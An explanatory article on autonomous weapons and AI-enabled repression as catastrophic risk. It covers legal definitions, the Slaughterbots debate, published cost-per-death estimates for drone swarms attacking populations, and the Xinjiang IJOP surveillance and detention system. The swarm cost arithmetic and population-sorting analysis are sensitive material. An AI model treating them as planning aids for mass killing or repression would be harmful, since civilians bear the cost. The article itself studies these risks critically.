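# Autonomous weapons and AI-enabled repression as a catastrophic risk to nations

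## What autonomous weapons are and how a nation could be destroyed or subdued

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Diplomats call the lethal kind "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Armed forces already use simple autonomous weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships. Newer concerns are about autonomous weapons that search for people and AI systems that monitor and classify whole populations. Since about 2015, some researchers and campaigners have argued that a state or a small group could use such systems to kill or subdue a nation's people on a scale that used to require an army, a police force or a nuclear weapon.

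### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects targets and applies force to them ("engages" them) without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, defines them this way. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses almost the same words in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). According to the ICRC, the weapon's sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal. The weapon compares the reading with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if the two match. The person who launched the weapon knows what kind of thing it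 will hit, but usually not which one, or exactly where and when.

A remotely piloted drone is clearly not an autonomous weapon, because a person picks the target and fires. The aircraft may navigate by itself for hours, but autonomy in navigation does not count.

In a drone with terminal guidance, software flies the last stretch, which may be the hardest, to a target that a person has already chosen. The American directive calls this a semi-autonomous weapon, and the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons likewise excludes systems whose only autonomy is locking on to a target that someone set beforehand.

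A ship's automatic missile defence is an autonomous weapon. It is a fast-firing gun that detects an incoming missile, selects it and shoots without waiting for approval, because many missiles can arrive within seconds. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who wrote a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe at the University of Cambridge, note that dozens of countries have had such guns on their warships for years. A sailor watches and can stop the firing, so under the American directive the gun is an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. It still counts as autonomous because it fires unless the sailor intervenes, whereas a piloted drone fires only if its pilot acts.

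A loitering munition that attacks radars is also autonomous, and it is an offensive weapon. It circles over an area until its sensor detects a signal that matches a radar's profile, and then it strikes. Its operator chooses the area and the type of target, but no person chooses the specific radar it hits.

The most extreme case is a swarm that picks its own targets. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, defines a drone swarm as several drones that share an objective and change their behaviour by communicating with one another. The study distinguishes this from "drones en masse", where people steer all the drones or program them in advance. A swarm can rearrange itself when it loses drones, but it is harder to build, particularly for groups without state backing, and defenders can also attack the communication between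 its drones.

Swarming and autonomy are separate properties, though people often confuse them. A swarm can coordinate its flight while a person chooses its targets, and a thousand drones with no link between them could each find and attack targets on their own. For killing on a large scale, autonomous targeting matters more than coordination, because without it people would have to spend their time choosing targets.

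### Where governments disagree about the line

Most of the dispute concerns weapons between terminal guidance and the radar hunter. If an operator selects a group of targets and the weapon attacks them one after another, the American directive treats the weapon as semi-autonomous as long as the group is a specific one, such as a single formation of enemy tanks. A weapon sent against every tank of a certain model does not qualify, because it chooses its own targets.

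The governments negotiating over these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, came to much the same view in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair of their group of experts recorded that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined. He added that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing", not its designer's purpose.

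In another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland raises a good objection to any exemption for targets chosen in advance. The longer a weapon flies and the further it roams, the less reliable the operator's judgement about the target becomes, so a weapon that formally has a human-chosen target may in practice strike on old information. Brazil had proposed wording to deal with this.

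South Korea and some others wanted the definition to mention lethal force explicitly. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' running draft, keeps a weapon within the definition even when someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects. This matters for repression because a government that wants to clear a square or keep people indoors might prefer machines that injure rather than kill.

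### Functions, supervision and intelligence

Whether a weapon is autonomous doesn't depend on how intelligent it is. A landmine fits the ICRC's definition because, once a person has laid it, a sensor as simple as a pressure plate detects a weight and sets it off under whoever is there. The American directive does not cover mines. AI lets a weapon recognise more kinds of things and operate in more places. It can also make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict, especially if the software keeps learning after launch. But even a very capable AI system is not an autonomous weapon if it needs a person's approval to apply force.

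The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes targeting decision-support systems, which propose people or places to attack and leave the approval to a person. These systems may draw on more data than any staff of analysts could read. The distinction matters because a person can refuse a proposal, but how much protection this gives depends on whether that person has the time, information and inclination to refuse. The experts' draft asks states to guard against automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine suggests. A system outside the definition could therefore contribute to a great many deaths even if a person approved every attack.

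For this reason much of the debate concerns human control, meaning a person's ability to understand, direct, limit and stop a weapon's use of force. Many states and campaigners use the term "meaningful human control". The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a somewhat weaker requirement for commanders. The experts' draft is more concrete. It would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself, prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and ensure that someone can switch it off in time or that it disables itself. Russia also calls human control important, but told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that each state should decide what form it takes, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

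Militaries now use autonomous weapons more cautiously than the definitions require. The ICRC finds that armed forces use most of these weapons where there are no civilians, that many are fixed in place, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the major exception. These limits reflect the tasks the weapons have been used for so far, and the ICRC sees the limits loosening as militaries invest in swarms, AI for targeting and offensive weapons.

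### What the law of war requires

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, has three basic rules for attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. They may not aim at civilians, except while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting, or at soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Proportionality forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians relative to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take all feasible steps to spare civilians. The law also bans weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit. It applies in civil wars and in wars between states, and it binds people whatever technology they use.

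Autonomous weapons make these rules harder to follow because people must judge in advance whether strikes will be lawful. On the ICRC's reading, a commander must be satisfied, when activating the weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful throughout the area and time in which it is active. This is manageable for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea, but much harder in a town. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while carrying soldiers, then returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. Targeting people is harder still, because a soldier can surrender in a moment and the weapon's target profile may not register it.

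These laws apply only in armed conflict. When police face a crowd in peacetime, human rights law applies instead, and it is stricter. Officers may use force only when absolutely necessary, as a last resort and in proportion. The ICRC warns that police could start using weapons built to target people in war, which would probably violate that standard.

A more basic limit is that the rules on distinction and precautions guide only commanders who want to spare civilians. A ruler or armed group that deliberately attacks civilians is already breaking the law, and better target recognition would only help them do it.

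### Three routes to catastrophe

The most obvious danger is direct mass killing, in which autonomous weapons kill a large part of a population. Rifles and piloted drones need human operators, so the number of people a force can kill has depended partly on how many people it can find to do the killing. Kallenborn expects that a massive swarm would need autonomous targeting because human operators could not keep up with it. Without operators, the killing would still be limited by production, money, delivery and the victims' defences.

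Those limits may be severe. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms are not likely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because production limits and costs make them uncompetitive with existing means of mass destruction. Whether swarms count as "weapons of mass destruction" is a separate dispute.

Mass suppression is control of a whole population by surveillance, propaganda and the threat or use of force, so that it can no longer resist or replace its rulers. It need not kill many people, because a regime that can find every organiser before the first meeting, and credibly threaten anyone who still turns up, may seldom have to shoot. Autonomous weapons would supply the force, and might end the ruler's dependence on soldiers and police who could refuse an order. But most of the suppression would rely on systems that are not weapons, and much of it would happen in peacetime, outside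 the reach of humanitarian law. Drone production and warhead counts are therefore poor measures of this danger, which depends on whether people could still organise, disobey and change their government, and whether the loss of that power would last.

The remaining route is a wider or nuclear war that military AI helps to start or escalate, but that people fight mainly with other weapons. Maas and colleagues discuss six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely, and they rate this danger well above that of swarms. The difference in destructive power explains most of the ranking. Nuclear arsenals already exist, so AI would only have to contribute to their use, while a swarm that could kill a million people would first have to be built, delivered and protected from countermeasures.

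### How many deaths count as a global catastrophe

Researchers use the term global catastrophic risk for a risk of very large loss of life across several regions of the world, but they disagree on how large the loss must be. Maas and colleagues set the threshold at one million or more deaths, across at least several regions, within minutes to several years. They chose this figure from within a range in an early definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Under that definition, an event that killed 10,000 people might not qualify, while one that killed ten million people or cost ten trillion dollars would, even if some region escaped unharmed. Bostrom and Ćirković leave the cases in between undecided. Maas and colleagues admit that any threshold is contestable, but say that military AI needs one more than most subjects do, because its scenarios may end in hundreds of thousands or a few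 million deaths.

Both definitions can miss the destruction of a nation. An attack that killed all five million people in a country would exceed the one million deaths that Maas and colleagues require, but it would fail their test because the deaths would all be in one region. It would also fall short of Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of ten million deaths, and it would not easily meet their financial threshold of ten trillion dollars, which is two million dollars per inhabitant. If the attackers instead killed a few thousand people and ruled the rest permanently, with no prospect of revolt or reform, the toll would be far below both death thresholds, even though the survivors would have lost any say in their future.

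The definitions suit their purpose of identifying dangers to humanity at large, but that purpose limits what anyone can conclude from them. Maas and colleagues judge that drone swarms are not yet likely to be a global catastrophic risk. That judgment leaves open whether swarms could destroy one small country, and it does not address whether AI could help somebody subdue it.

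## The warning about killer drone swarms and the first estimates of their death toll, 2015 to 2023

Early campaigners against autonomous weapons worried mostly that the machines would make mistakes. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch asked the AI researcher Stuart Russell to support a ban, and raised the possibility of robots attacking children playing with toy guns. A UN report that year warned that the weapons might hit civilians by accident, and the same concern helped prompt the CCW's first discussion of them in 2014. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Russell, 2022) describes this history and calls the focus on accidental targeting a strategic mistake.

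Engineers can answer the argument from mistakes by building a weapon that makes fewer of them. American and British diplomats at the CCW were already claiming that automatic target recognition would be more accurate and so reduce the risk to civilians. Russell replied that this assumes armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If more parties used them, more often and against other kinds of target, far more civilians could die, however accurate each strike was.

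### Why autonomy makes a weapon scalable

Russell put a different argument to the diplomats in Geneva in 2015, when the CCW invited him to speak as an AI expert. He didn't expect moral appeals to sway governments that distrust one another's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest. He argued that a lethal machine without a human operator can be far smaller and cheaper than a tank, an attack helicopter or a soldier with a gun. Nobody has to supervise each one, so whoever owns a million can send them all at once. He thought the endpoint would be "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

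Autonomous weapons are scalable because an attacker who wants to kill ten times as many people needs ten times as many machines, but not ten times as many soldiers or drone pilots. Russell adds that a conflict could grow smoothly from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without anyone crossing an obvious threshold, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon.

He used "selective" to mean that the owner could program the weapons to kill only certain people, such as all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of a religious group. An attack would also leave buildings standing and the ground free of radiation, which might appeal to an attacker who wanted the territory.

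The argument is right about operators, but it leaves out a lot of other labour, because people still have to build, store, transport and launch a million drones. Aerial bombing had also weakened the link between the number of attackers and the number of deaths long before autonomous drones. Autonomy removes the person who aims at each victim and could refuse to do so, and a worker who assembles drones for a defence ministry may never learn what they are for.

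People also disagreed about how soon anyone could build such weapons. Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners said 20 to 30 years. Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops", and Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some degree of autonomy was probably already achievable in some scenarios. Russell agreed with the short estimates because the component technologies already existed separately. He also pointed out that a self-driving car cannot make any mistakes, whereas an army may accept a weapon that works 80% of the time and can send three if it is worried about failure. The chance of all three failing would be less than 1% if their failures were independent, but a shared software fault or a good jammer could stop all three.

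Russell recalls that the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk, but the Americans and British did not. He thought the United States had accepted the same argument before. In 1966, American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons would become a cheap, widespread means of mass extermination. President Nixon became convinced that these weapons would end up making the country less secure, and renounced them unilaterally in 1969.

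### The letter of 2015 and the film of 2017

In July 2015 Russell and his allies published an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The signatories included 4,667 AI researchers, among them almost all of the field's leaders, and nearly 27,000 other people. The signatures showed that the profession wanted a ban, but they were not evidence that its fears about scale were correct.

Two years later Russell made a short film, *Slaughterbots*, with professional film-makers and funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. In one storyline the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny drone that finds and kills chosen people. In the other, unknown attackers use such drones against the US Congress and against university students in several countries. Kallenborn recalls in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the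 film's arms company promises to wipe out half a city for $25 million.

The film premiered at the CCW in November 2017. By the end of 2018 it had more than 70 million views, according to Future of Life Institute figures that Kallenborn cites. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI mistook the film's sales pitch for a real one. But the Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

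These reactions were about whether anyone could build the drone at all. The critics had more to say about the film's more important claim, that somebody would build hundreds of thousands of the drones and get them past every defence.

### Scharre's doubts and the replies to them

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, criticised the film in a 2017 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, "Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'". He doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones to kill large numbers of people and that defences would fail to stop them. He also doubted that terrorists would get the drones from armies or could carry out large coordinated attacks with them.

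Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in 2018. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, an assessment by Turchin from about the same time, summarises their case that nations may have an incentive to build large drone forces, that defence is hard, and that terrorists could acquire many drones and coordinate an attack. Scharre responded in another article that he still had doubts. But his dissertation, which Aguirre later quoted, concludes that widespread deployment of autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability because of unintended killings, and it recommends regulation.

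Turchin thinks countries could build enormous drone forces for the same reason the Soviet Union built so many nuclear weapons. He estimates that the Soviet arsenal was around 100 times larger than it needed to be to do unacceptable damage to an undefended United States, because planners expected to lose most of it to a first strike and missile defences. Ordinary war seems a simpler and more likely reason for mass production. Kallenborn expects infantry to be ideal targets for swarms, since soldiers on foot spread out and seldom have air defences. A government could therefore build a great many anti-personnel drones for ordinary war and end up with a weapon of mass destruction without ever deciding to build one.

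Scharre made a strong point about defences, and Kallenborn draws on his work to list many of them: lasers, machine guns, microwaves that damage electronics, jamming, other swarms, and nets. Turchin replies that these defences can protect a few people well for a short time, but not billions of people for long.

The fullest debate on this took place in 2020, in the comments under Aguirre (2020), *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. A sceptical reader argued that small drones have a short range and soon run out of power. The reader added that most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles at any given moment, and that those who saw an attack would warn the rest, so the attack would probably be over in minutes. Aguirre, a co-author of the 2018 reply, called this highly speculative and said it assumed that attackers would improve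 little while governments managed to protect every soft target. The reader answered that anyone who imagines attackers improving should imagine the same of defenders.

The sceptic seems right about a surprise attack by a small group on a city at peace. The argument is weaker for an army that has already occupied the city, because people can't stay indoors for months.

The critics had the stronger argument about terrorists. The same reader said that building hundreds of thousands of autonomous drones is a serious industrial undertaking that no group could manage without a state. Aguirre agreed that smaller states that make or buy the weapons posed a far greater risk of attacks with more than a thousand casualties. But he added that manufacturers export drones and that weapons pass from their first owners to others, as some have from Syria to Hezbollah. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023),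 in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, also think it unlikely that a non-state group could attack on a global scale, and say it would struggle to prepare such an attack undetected. The film's unidentified attackers are therefore its least convincing part, unless a state is behind them.

Actual attacks offered very little evidence either way. The nearest case Kallenborn found came in January 2018, when Syrian rebels sent a group of crude home-made drones against Russian forces in Syria. Kallenborn puts the number of drones at 13 in one account and 10 in another, while Turchin puts it at 31. Russia said it had stopped them all and suffered no injuries, but the group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed an air-defence launcher worth some $400 million. Kallenborn found no independent confirmation. He also classes the attack as drones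 en masse rather than a swarm, because the drones didn't communicate with each other. The attack shows that an armed group would try to use drones this way, but not how many people such an attack could kill.

### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Governments have treaties against weapons of mass destruction and agencies to track them, and they are much more willing to go to war over them than over other arms. The term traditionally covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Kallenborn asked whether it should also cover drone swarms, but found no settled definition to test them against, since the US government alone had used 20 definitions. He then looked at why people set these weapons apart and found three reasons: how much harm they do, the moral objection to weapons that can't spare civilians, and their unusual ways of killing, such as disease or radiation.

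Kallenborn concluded that drone swarms as a class are not weapons of mass destruction, because some are unarmed and people may choose the targets of others. He argued that armed swarms that move and choose targets by themselves do qualify on the grounds of harm and morality, though not on their way of killing, because they use ordinary bullets and explosives. Their owner can add drones until the swarm passes any death toll set as the threshold. Their software could not reliably tell a farmer holding a rake from a soldier holding a rifle, or recognise that a soldier was too sick or badly wounded to be a lawful target. Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of 'WMD'*, adds that drones which share information can also share errors, so one drone's mistake about a line of civilian vehicles could spread to the whole swarm.

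The claim about thresholds is close to true by definition, since artillery would also pass any threshold if one counted enough guns. As evidence that swarms are easy to enlarge, Kallenborn cites the technology company Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But he also notes that the drones in the 2018 Olympics light show followed a preset programme and did not communicate. Such displays show that people can keep a couple of thousand drones in the air together, but not that the drones could find anybody.

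Kallenborn and the other advocates of the label also disagree about how well these swarms would discriminate between targets. He includes them partly because they do it so badly, while Russell and Aguirre fear them partly because they could accurately pick out an ethnic group or a list of named people. Both fears can be justified at once. Telling a lawful target from an unlawful one takes judgement about what a person is doing, whereas a killer who selects victims by appearance needs only crude recognition and may not care about errors. Kallenborn also warns that swarms could attract genocidal governments, because signs of ethnicity are often visible.

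Better software could make this worse. The roboticist Noel Sharkey said in 2012 that within 50 years machines might have a limited ability to tell combatants from civilians in narrow circumstances. Another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, thinks they may eventually do this better than soldiers, because they can hold fire without needing to protect themselves. If Arkin is right, swarms would lose one of the two properties that put them in Kallenborn's category at about the time they became most useful for selective killing.

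Kallenborn then assessed how well swarms would serve the purposes for which states have wanted weapons of mass destruction. He thought they would be very good at killing unprotected people but rather poor at deterring a state, because a deterrent works only if the enemy believes it will get through. There are few defences against a nuclear missile, whereas researchers at Bard College had counted 537 counter-drone systems on the market. In one simulation he cites, eight drones were enough to overwhelm an American destroyer's defences and would probably have scored four hits, but available jamming equipment could have cut the number of hits considerably. Swarms would also be poorly suited to assassinations in which a government wanted to deny involvement, because they are noisy and conspicuous and some drones would fall where investigators could collect them.

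A weapon that works well against unprotected people but badly against a well-defended state is of limited use to a government that wants to prevent a war. It is more useful to one that wants to kill civilians. Its limited value as a deterrent also weakens Turchin's nuclear analogy, since states built huge nuclear arsenals to deter each other.

Most objections to the label are to the term itself, which critics find vague and say lumps together weapons that differ enormously in what they can do. They also say it let the public confuse suspected chemical and biological weapons with nuclear ones before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kallenborn replies that the usual substitute, "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons", lumps together the same things and gives no rule for admitting a new one. On the Iraq point, he cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll in which only 17% of Americans favoured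 military involvement in Syria, but 63% would favour it if the government used chemical weapons on its people. The pollsters had named chemical weapons specifically, so he thinks people's fear did not come from the vaguer term.

That answer is fair for chemical weapons, which people had feared for a century, but it doesn't show how the public would react to drones with the same label. The critics' worry that the label could help to justify a needless war still seems reasonable. The label also needs a threshold. Kallenborn's rule of thumb is 1,000 drones, each with a small explosive charge, but he admits that an adversary might build a swarm of 999.

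Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have some definite legal effects. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty forbid states to place such weapons on the ocean floor or in orbit, and neither treaty defines the term, so both could apply to swarms. But neither would protect a city from drones launched from a field within range.

### What it would cost to kill 100,000 people

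Aguirre defends the label with a definition of his own. A weapon of mass destruction, he says, is one through which a single person can directly cause many deaths with very little supporting organisation, such as an army to command. This is close to Russell's idea of scalability, and Aguirre put a price on it. His calculation amounts to a short formula:

cost = deaths × unit price × delivery factor ÷ success rate

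Aguirre supposes that mass production could bring the price of a small lethal drone down to $100, which he doubles to $200 to cover delivery. If half the drones succeed and each of those kills one person, the attacker needs two drones per victim, at a cost of $400. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. Aguirre compares this with a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on the centre of San Francisco, which would kill an estimated 200,000 people. He estimates that nuclear warheads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars each, after billions for development.

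By the same arithmetic, the $25 million in the film would pay for 62,500 deaths, which is half a city's population only if the city has about 125,000 inhabitants.

The total depends heavily on the success rate and the unit price, and Aguirre gives no measurements for either. The first row below uses his numbers. The other rows change one or two of them and keep the delivery factor at 2.

| Deaths | Unit price | Success rate | Cost per death | Drones needed | Total cost |
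|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100 | 50% | $400 | 200,000 | $40 million |
| 1 million | $100 | 50% | $400 | 2 million | $400 million |
| 1 million | $100 | 5% | $4,000 | 20 million | $4 billion |
| 1 million | $1,000 | 5% | $40,000 | 20 million | $40 billion |

A success rate of 5% is not especially pessimistic. If a drone has an even chance at each of four steps (working properly, getting past the defences, finding somebody and killing that person), it succeeds about 6% of the time. The higher unit price is plausible too, since the sceptic in the comments noted that consumer drones able to fly more than a kilometre cost several hundred or several thousand dollars.

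The formula also treats the success rate as fixed, but it would almost certainly fall during an attack. The first victims would be people caught in the open, and everybody else would then take shelter, so killing the millionth person would cost the attacker much more than killing the first. However, the unit price should fall as production grows.

Even so, cost alone doesn't rule out an attack by a state, because a large military power could afford $4 billion. The 20 million drones look like the bigger obstacle, and a small group would have trouble hiding even 200,000.

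### The case against a global catastrophe

Maas and colleagues examine Aguirre's figures in detail and, on that basis, doubt that swarms could soon cause a global catastrophe. They first compare swarms with weapons that states already own. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs an estimated $4.9 million, and a Minuteman III missile about $48.5 million with its three warheads. Estimates for a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. If each of the Minuteman's warheads killed 200,000 people, as in Aguirre's San Francisco example, the missile would cost about $81 per death, a fifth of Aguirre's figure for drones.

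Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. They concede that swarms could still compete because they are easier to obtain and don't require closely controlled materials such as those in a nuclear bomb. Easier access matters because most governments have no nuclear weapons and could not buy one at any of these prices. A government that already has them gains little from a more expensive way to kill a city's population.

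Maas and colleagues then consider production. In 2019 the defence information company Janes expected the world to buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020, and forecasters expected annual sales to reach 9.6 million by 2030. The two million drones in the table therefore equal 40% of consumer sales in 2020, and 20 million equal four years of sales at that rate. Maas and colleagues accept that an attack with a million deaths could become possible if the entire commercial industry made weapons, but in 2023 they saw little sign of that. The war in Ukraine has since involved far more attack drones than the 2,000 Janes forecast for the whole world.

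They consider several ways around the limit. Larger drones could each kill dozens of people, but then the supply of munitions would be the constraint. Governments that expected a war with an equally strong opponent might raise production sharply, and in 2020 the US Navy was already discussing tactics against "super swarms" of up to a million drones. Prices could also fall. None of this addresses delivery, which Aguirre accounts for by doubling the unit price. That may underestimate the cost if the drones have to cross an ocean or a defended border.

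Turchin considers a more extreme case, killing everyone. He rounds the world's population up to 10 billion and takes the cheapest drones with a camera, at $30 each. If every drone killed one person and delivery cost nothing, the total would be $300 billion. He thinks a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a project, which allows $10 a drone. With Aguirre's allowances for delivery and failure, the price would have to fall to $2.50 a drone, or to 25 cents if only 5% succeeded.

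Turchin thought drones could be made for around $1 each. He based this on a learning curve, in which a thousandfold increase in production cuts the cost to a seventh, and on a forecast that consumers would buy 67 million drones in 2021. Maas and colleagues' chapter gives a figure of about five million for 2020, which suggests the forecast was more than ten times too high.

His conclusions are more cautious than his price estimates. He argues that swarms could cause a global catastrophe only if several conditions were met together. More advanced AI would have to arrive late, because otherwise it would become the greater danger first. Drones would have to cost less than $10 and perhaps less than $1, defences would have to lag behind, and governments would have to adopt swarms as strategic weapons for use against civilians. He puts the probability that all this ends in human extinction at about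 1%, but he doesn't derive the number, so it is best read as an expression of doubt. He thinks swarms are much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation during a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. Maas and colleagues summarise his work with David Denkenberger, which similarly concluded that enough drones, or a mistaken command to an autonomous army, could cause a global catastrophe, but that broad instability is more likely.

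Killing everyone in one nation would take far fewer drones than killing everyone in the world. At Aguirre's prices, killing all five million people in a small country would take 10 million drones and cost $2 billion. At a 5% success rate, it would take 100 million drones and cost $20 billion. These are probably underestimates, because the last survivors would be the hardest to reach. The figures are still enormous, but they no longer depend on drones that cost a dollar.

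Maas and colleagues make one important exception to their conclusion, for genocide and mass internal repression. They describe both as under-explored and ask for more research. Several of their reasons for doubt are weaker in these cases. A government that attacks part of its own population already controls the territory, so its drones don't have to get past another country's air defences. Its victims are unlikely to own jamming equipment. It can carry out the killing over months, and its records may show who the victims are and where they live.

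Aguirre wrote that autonomous weapons could make it easier for states to use violence against their own citizens, but he thought it unclear whether those states would become more or less stable. Another reader of his post suggested that if the weapons let autocrats stay in power without popular support, this could be one of their most troubling consequences.

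## AI systems that sort a population, from Xinjiang to Gaza, 2016 to 2026

A government that turns on part of its own population has to identify and locate those people. Police states used to do this with informers and card files. Since about 2016 the Chinese authorities in Xinjiang have used software to help choose people for detention, and journalists have reported that the Israeli army used software in Gaza to choose people to kill. Neither system is an autonomous weapon, because people still authorised the arrests and the strikes.

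### How records become a list

Officials first collect data on everybody, such as where phones have been, who called whom and which cars passed a checkpoint. They then link the records, usually through an identity-card number, so that a phone, a car, an electricity meter and a face all lead to the same person. Software scores each person, either by fixed rules or with a statistical model that measures how closely that person resembles known targets. Someone in authority sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes on a list. Officials may then review the names before police or soldiers act on them.

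Setting the threshold is a policy decision, though it looks like a technical one. Lowering it can add thousands of names even when no one has learned anything new about those people.

Even a very accurate test flags mostly the wrong people if real targets are rare. Suppose that 10,000 of a country's 10 million people are real targets, and that a test is right 99% of the time about targets and 99% of the time about everybody else. It flags 9,900 of the targets. It also flags 1% of the other 9,990,000 people, which is 99,900. Only about 9% of the 109,800 names on the list are real targets. The table shows how the list changes when officials raise the threshold, assuming that a stricter test wrongly flags fewer people but eventually misses more targets.

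| Right about targets | Right about others | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of list who are targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9,900 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 9,000 | 999 | 90% |

Human review could correct the first list. If reviewers were also right 99% of the time, and their mistakes were independent of the software's, they would clear all but 999 of the innocent people and keep 9,801 of the targets. But a reviewer who looks only at the record the software used will tend to make the same mistakes. Careful review is also slow. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name would finish the list in 610 hours, but spending a full working day on each name would take about 440 officers a year.

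This is a good argument against the claim that such a system is precise, but it doesn't protect people from a ruler who is willing to detain the innocent. By locking up everyone on the first list, the ruler would catch 99% of the targets while imprisoning 1.1% of the population.

### What the Xinjiang police app collected

Xinjiang is a region in China's far northwest, home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Uyghurs rioted in its capital in 2009, killing nearly 200 people, and attacks from 2013 on killed dozens more in several Chinese cities. In late 2016 the government began a campaign of mass detention, and by credible estimates it held up to a million people in "political education" camps.

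Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) gives the most detailed account of the software behind the campaign. It examines the mobile app that officials use to work with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system supplied by a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it to see what officials enter and what instructions they receive. The researchers had no password and didn't connect to the servers, so they could study the forms and many of the rules, but not the central software that receives the data and sends the alerts.

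The authorities had taken DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones recorded people's movements, and the platform also seems to have used parcel delivery data. Officials used the app to add a person's height, bank account, relatives and car, including its colour, and linked everything to the person's national identity number.

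The app also listed 36 "person types" for special attention. A few were obviously related to security, such as people who knew how to make explosives. Others covered people who used an abnormal amount of electricity, rarely used their front door, enthusiastically collected money for a mosque or stayed away from Communist Party events. Officials had to record whether anyone used any of 51 suspicious internet tools, which included WhatsApp, Skype and iMessage.

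People couldn't easily escape by avoiding the technology, because that was treated as suspicious too. One person type covered people who had stopped using smartphones, and another covered people whose movements no longer appeared in the records.

How much of this was AI is less clear. James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese government documents, described the platform to journalists as a machine-learning system that substitutes AI for human judgment. But Human Rights Watch found that much of it appeared to run on simple conditional rules. For example, if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, the platform tells an official to investigate. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central software, so Mulvenon may be right about that part, but nothing found in the app requires machine learning. AI was more clearly used to recognise faces and vehicles on camera. For selecting people,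 the linked records and the willingness to treat ordinary behaviour as suspicious seem to have mattered more than sophisticated prediction.

### From a flag to a camp

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) obtained four secret bulletins that officials had written about the platform in June 2017. According to Bulletin No. 14, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious persons" in one week. Security officials put 15,683 of them in internment camps and formally arrested another 706, together about two-thirds of the list.

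The bulletin also gave reasons why officials had not detained the rest. Some people couldn't be found, and others had died, but someone else was still using their identity cards. Students and government officials were sometimes "difficult to handle". The reasons ICIJ mentions do not include an investigator examining the evidence and clearing someone. That fits the leaked instructions, under which officials were to detain people unless they could rule out the suspicion.

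At that week's rate, the camps would have taken in a million people in about 64 weeks, which is consistent with outside estimates, though a single week may not be typical. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication". It said that the camps were vocational training centres whose students could go home regularly, and that there had been no terrorist incident in the three years since its measures began. Mulvenon judged the documents authentic because they exactly matched the official templates for classified papers.

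Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a different leak, a spreadsheet naming more than 2,000 people in Aksu, a prefecture of Xinjiang, whom the IJOP had flagged and officials then detained between mid-2016 and late 2018. The entry for one woman gave "links to sensitive countries" as the reason and recorded, to the second, four calls from a foreign number. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, the woman's sister answered. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but didn't accuse any of those people of committing, supporting or planning violence. About four in five of that group were listed because they were related to someone else under suspicion.

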